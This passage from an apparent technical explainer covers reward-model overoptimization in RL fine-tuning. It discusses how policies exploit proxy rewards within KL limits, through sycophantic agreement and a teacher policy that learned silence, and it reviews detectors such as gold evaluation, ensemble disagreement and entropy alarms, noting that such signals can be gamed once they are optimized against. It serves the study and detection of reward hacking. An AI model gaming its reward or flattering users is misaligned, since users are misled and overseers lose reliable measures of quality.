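They give an example in which a fairly innocent dependence is enough. True utility is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but for mediocre ones, with utility between −1 and 1, it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the responses with very high scores are mediocre ones with large errors, because an error of 7 is far more common than a utility of 8. Selecting ever higher scores therefore can't push the average utility much past 1. (The paper gives the limit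 as 0, but responses with a utility near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, so the limit should be 1.)

### Cheap changes of style

A policy can exploit a reward model within a KL limit even when the exploit doesn't earn an extreme reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that KL divergence combines all changes into one number, regardless of their direction. Its example is a sycophantic tone, which a policy can exploit with little effect on the total.

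Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's mistaken opinion in one reply out of ten, and the trained policy agrees in every reply. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The entropy loss is only 0.33 nats if agreeing and disagreeing replies are equally varied. A developer who allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats, as Ziegler and colleagues did for one task, would still have 7.7 nats left. In a reply of a hundred tokens, the KL divergence averages 0.023 nats per token.

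Adopting a tone like this adds little KL divergence because the reference policy already uses it sometimes. A behavior adds more KL divergence the rarer it is under the reference policy, but people may strongly dislike a behavior that isn't rare.

### Staying close to an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL limits give only weak protection against behavior that no person would ever show, because the reference policy is only an imitation of people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitation takes it 1% of the time, and the trained policy matches the imitation. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the imitation is then zero, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

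A good imitation can make such mistakes because it has to predict what people would do in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of past behavior and halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. One explanation is that people will keep behaving as they have. Another is that they will do so until some particular event, then start maximizing a reward. If the event has never happened, no amount of past data can distinguish the two explanations.

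If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor must assign it at least about a millionth of its total probability. Switching to the new behavior therefore adds at most 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, to the policy's KL divergence, however long the behavior lasts. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly.

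They tested part of this argument with a simulated conversation. A policy wrote a teacher's lines, and the language model Mixtral, which was also the reference policy, wrote a student's. The reward was higher when a classifier judged the student's replies to be more positive, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's design capped its total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

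At 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the classifier scored these empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. Because the exchanges were short, there was room for many more scored replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added little to the divergence. At 10 nats, the policy also moved toward silence, but less reliably.

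GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unoptimized model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time and to those of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time. Optimization had therefore made the teacher worse than the unoptimized model while KL stayed within a modest limit. The researchers compared only finished policies, so their results don't locate a peak in gold reward.

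Cohen and colleagues did not report entropy, but it might have exposed this exploit because a long run of silences is very predictable. The judge also found the unoptimized conversations more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat ones 96% of the time.

KL divergence per token would have been misleading. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the limit on total KL divergence, the average per token had to fall, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. They recommend that developers think in terms of the total.

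### Signals that include the reward model

To detect these failures, a developer needs a signal that depends on the reward model's errors. The most direct is gold reward, measured on prompts held out from training. It can detect any decline the judge recognizes, whatever the cause. But *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) notes that training runs usually lack such an evaluation, so the loss and reward curves look healthy until someone reviews the finished model.

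Researchers can't test gold evaluation as a detector in the usual way, because a fall in gold reward is what defines overoptimization. The practical difficulty is noise. If the policy's win rate against a fixed set of answers drops from 60% to 55%, a developer needs about 780 comparisons at each checkpoint for the drop to be twice its standard error. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

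Disagreement between reward models is easier to measure. If several models trained with different random seeds score a response very differently, at least some of the scores must be wrong. Coste and colleagues found that penalizing disagreement during training reduced overoptimization, which suggests that models tend to disagree about overrated responses. However, they did not test whether disagreement rises before the gold score peaks. Models trained on the same comparisons can also share a flaw, such as a preference for long answers, and then they will agree on the wrong score.

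Reward models built for different purposes are less likely to share flaws. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo to raise its score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its prompt. By step 200, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, while the scores from two models of human preference, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1%. By step 400, the CLIP score was up by 7.3%, but the HPS and HP scores were down by 2.8% and 4.4%.

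Averages can hide such conflicts, so Ba and colleagues also count the share of images that score higher than the starting model's on every reward model, and the share that score lower on all of them. When they trained on HPS alone, 88% of the images scored higher than the starting model's on HPS, but only 8% scored higher on all four reward models.

A reward model turns a response into a vector before scoring it, and the *Cluster Separation Index* uses these vectors to detect overoptimization. Wang and colleagues describe work by Miao and colleagues, who built a reward model that compresses the vector to keep mainly what is relevant to human preference. Ordinary responses then lie in a compact region, and Miao and colleagues found that responses from overoptimized policies fall outside it. The index flags such extreme outliers as an early sign of overoptimization.

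The index tests more directly than KL divergence whether the policy has left the range where the reward model is reliable. A harmless swap of synonyms may change the vector very little, even if it adds many nats of KL divergence. But the index will probably miss a familiar kind of response that the reward model has always overrated, such as polite agreement. Wang and colleagues' survey doesn't report how early the index rises or how often it gives a false alarm, so a developer would have to calibrate it against gold evaluations.

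The survey covers two other signals that could be useful:

- *Evaluator Stress Tests* alter the policy's responses during training, then compare how the score reacts to changes in formatting and to damage to the meaning. If formatting matters more, the policy's gains in score may be superficial.
- *Energy loss* compares the size of the activations in the policy's final layer with that in the initial model. Miao and colleagues observed a sharp drop in the size of these activations during reward hacking, which they link to the policy ignoring the prompt. It needs no second model, but it also contains no direct information about the reward model.

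Wang and colleagues warn that any of these signals can stop being useful if developers build it into the training objective, because the policy then learns to satisfy it too. Using a signal only to decide when to stop training should put less optimization pressure on it.

### A test of simple statistics as detectors

Ba and colleagues also tested whether ordinary statistics could detect reward hacking in an image generator. They trained it on four reward models at once: CLIP, HPS, HP and ICT, which, like CLIP, measures how well images match their prompts. Every 100 steps, they generated 50 images for the same prompt. Human experts judged that reward hacking caused by HPS began at step 200.

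| Step | Mean HPS score | KL, HPS | KL, HP | KL, CLIP | KL, ICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.256 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 0.253 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| 300 | 0.245 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 0.230 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 0.224 | 19.6 | 11.3 | 18.1 | 9.6 |

The mean HPS score declined gradually, with no sudden drop at step 200. The standard deviations were no more useful. ICT's, for example, went from 0.124 to 0.118 at step 200 and dropped clearly only at step 300, to 0.082. KL divergence jumped at step 200, but it did so for all four reward models at once, so the jump wasn't evidence that HPS was the cause.

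KL divergence also fell back at step 300, while the hacking continued. A developer who checked only at that step would have seen lower values for HPS, CLIP and ICT than at step 100. Prompts were also hard to compare because their statistics varied so much. At step 300, the mean CLIP score ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 across three prompts.

This result is weak evidence about the KL divergence of a language model's policy. Ba and colleagues list a separate value for each reward model, but a policy has only one KL divergence from its reference, so they appear to have compared distributions of scores instead. Fifty images are also too few to measure a divergence of 20 nats directly, so the values must depend heavily on assumptions about the tails. And the test tracks only one prompt over time.

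Ba and colleagues had more success giving GPT-4o the images along with descriptions of the damage each reward model typically causes, such as the oversaturated colors and vertical stripes from HPS. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples. Each check cost $0.015, and the checks added up to 0.4% of the training cost. Developers of language models could do the same with sampled responses, although a model prompted to find known kinds of damage may miss new ones.

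### What an entropy alarm predicts

Verma's guide, which draws on training runs on one or a few GPUs, calls entropy per token the "single most predictive panel" on a training dashboard. The other panels show the mean and standard deviation of the reward, KL divergence, gradient size, and the share of badly formatted outputs. Verma says these give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The guide suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 nats per token for about 10 steps, or if KL divergence exceeds about 0.5.

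In these runs, falling entropy predicts training collapse. Typically, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, usually between steps 20 and 50, and the responses to a prompt become identical. Identical responses earn the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. This is a serious failure, but it differs from a gold peak, where the policy keeps learning and the proxy reward keeps rising.

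Verma lists other signs for failures in which the reward rises while quality falls. When a policy learns to earn reward with repetitive nonsense, KL divergence rises and the score from an independent judge falls, usually between steps 50 and 150. When the KL penalty is too weak, KL divergence keeps rising and performance on a held-out evaluation declines, typically between steps 100 and 300. When a policy pads its answers, their length grows while accuracy stays flat. Verma does not list entropy as a sign of any of these failures.

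Even this evidence applies only indirectly to learned reward models, because all of Verma's runs used rewards that a program can check. The thresholds may not transfer either. If the KL limit of 0.5 is per token, it allows a total KL of 50 over a hundred-token response, which is much looser than Ziegler and colleagues' targets.

### Reading a live run

KL divergence is still useful for deciding when to measure gold reward. A developer can save a checkpoint and run a gold evaluation each time KL divergence doubles, continue until gold reward clearly falls, and then return to the best checkpoint. If gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law, one of these checkpoints will have at least 98% of the maximum gain. Going from 1 nat to 128 takes eight evaluations of 780 comparisons each, or about 6,200 comparisons in total. This schedule fails if the policy learns an exploit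 while KL divergence is flat, so it needs a backup rule, such as an evaluation after a fixed number of steps.

Between evaluations, the two measures can suggest where to look. The table assumes that proxy reward is still rising and that both measures are calculated per response.

| KL divergence | Entropy | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Normal improvement; collapse onto a few answers; repetition | Gold evaluation; distinct meanings per prompt |
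| Up | Flat | A new style; swapped synonyms; gains on some prompts that cancel losses on others | Responses with the largest log-ratios; entropy for each prompt |
| Up | Up | Longer responses; an entropy bonus or loose clipping; a reward that favors rare answers; garbled text | Both measures per token; a random sample of responses |
| Flat | Down | A KL limit that still lets the policy narrow to common answers; clipped log-ratios; a reference policy that keeps changing | KL estimator and reference policy; distinct meanings per prompt |
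| Flat | Flat | An exploit that is rare, cheap or confined to a few prompts; small but real improvements | Highest proxy rewards in each batch; disagreement between reward models; gold evaluation |
| Flat | Up | An entropy bonus combined with a KL limit; a change in temperature, prompts or response length | Sampling settings; mean response length; a random sample of responses |
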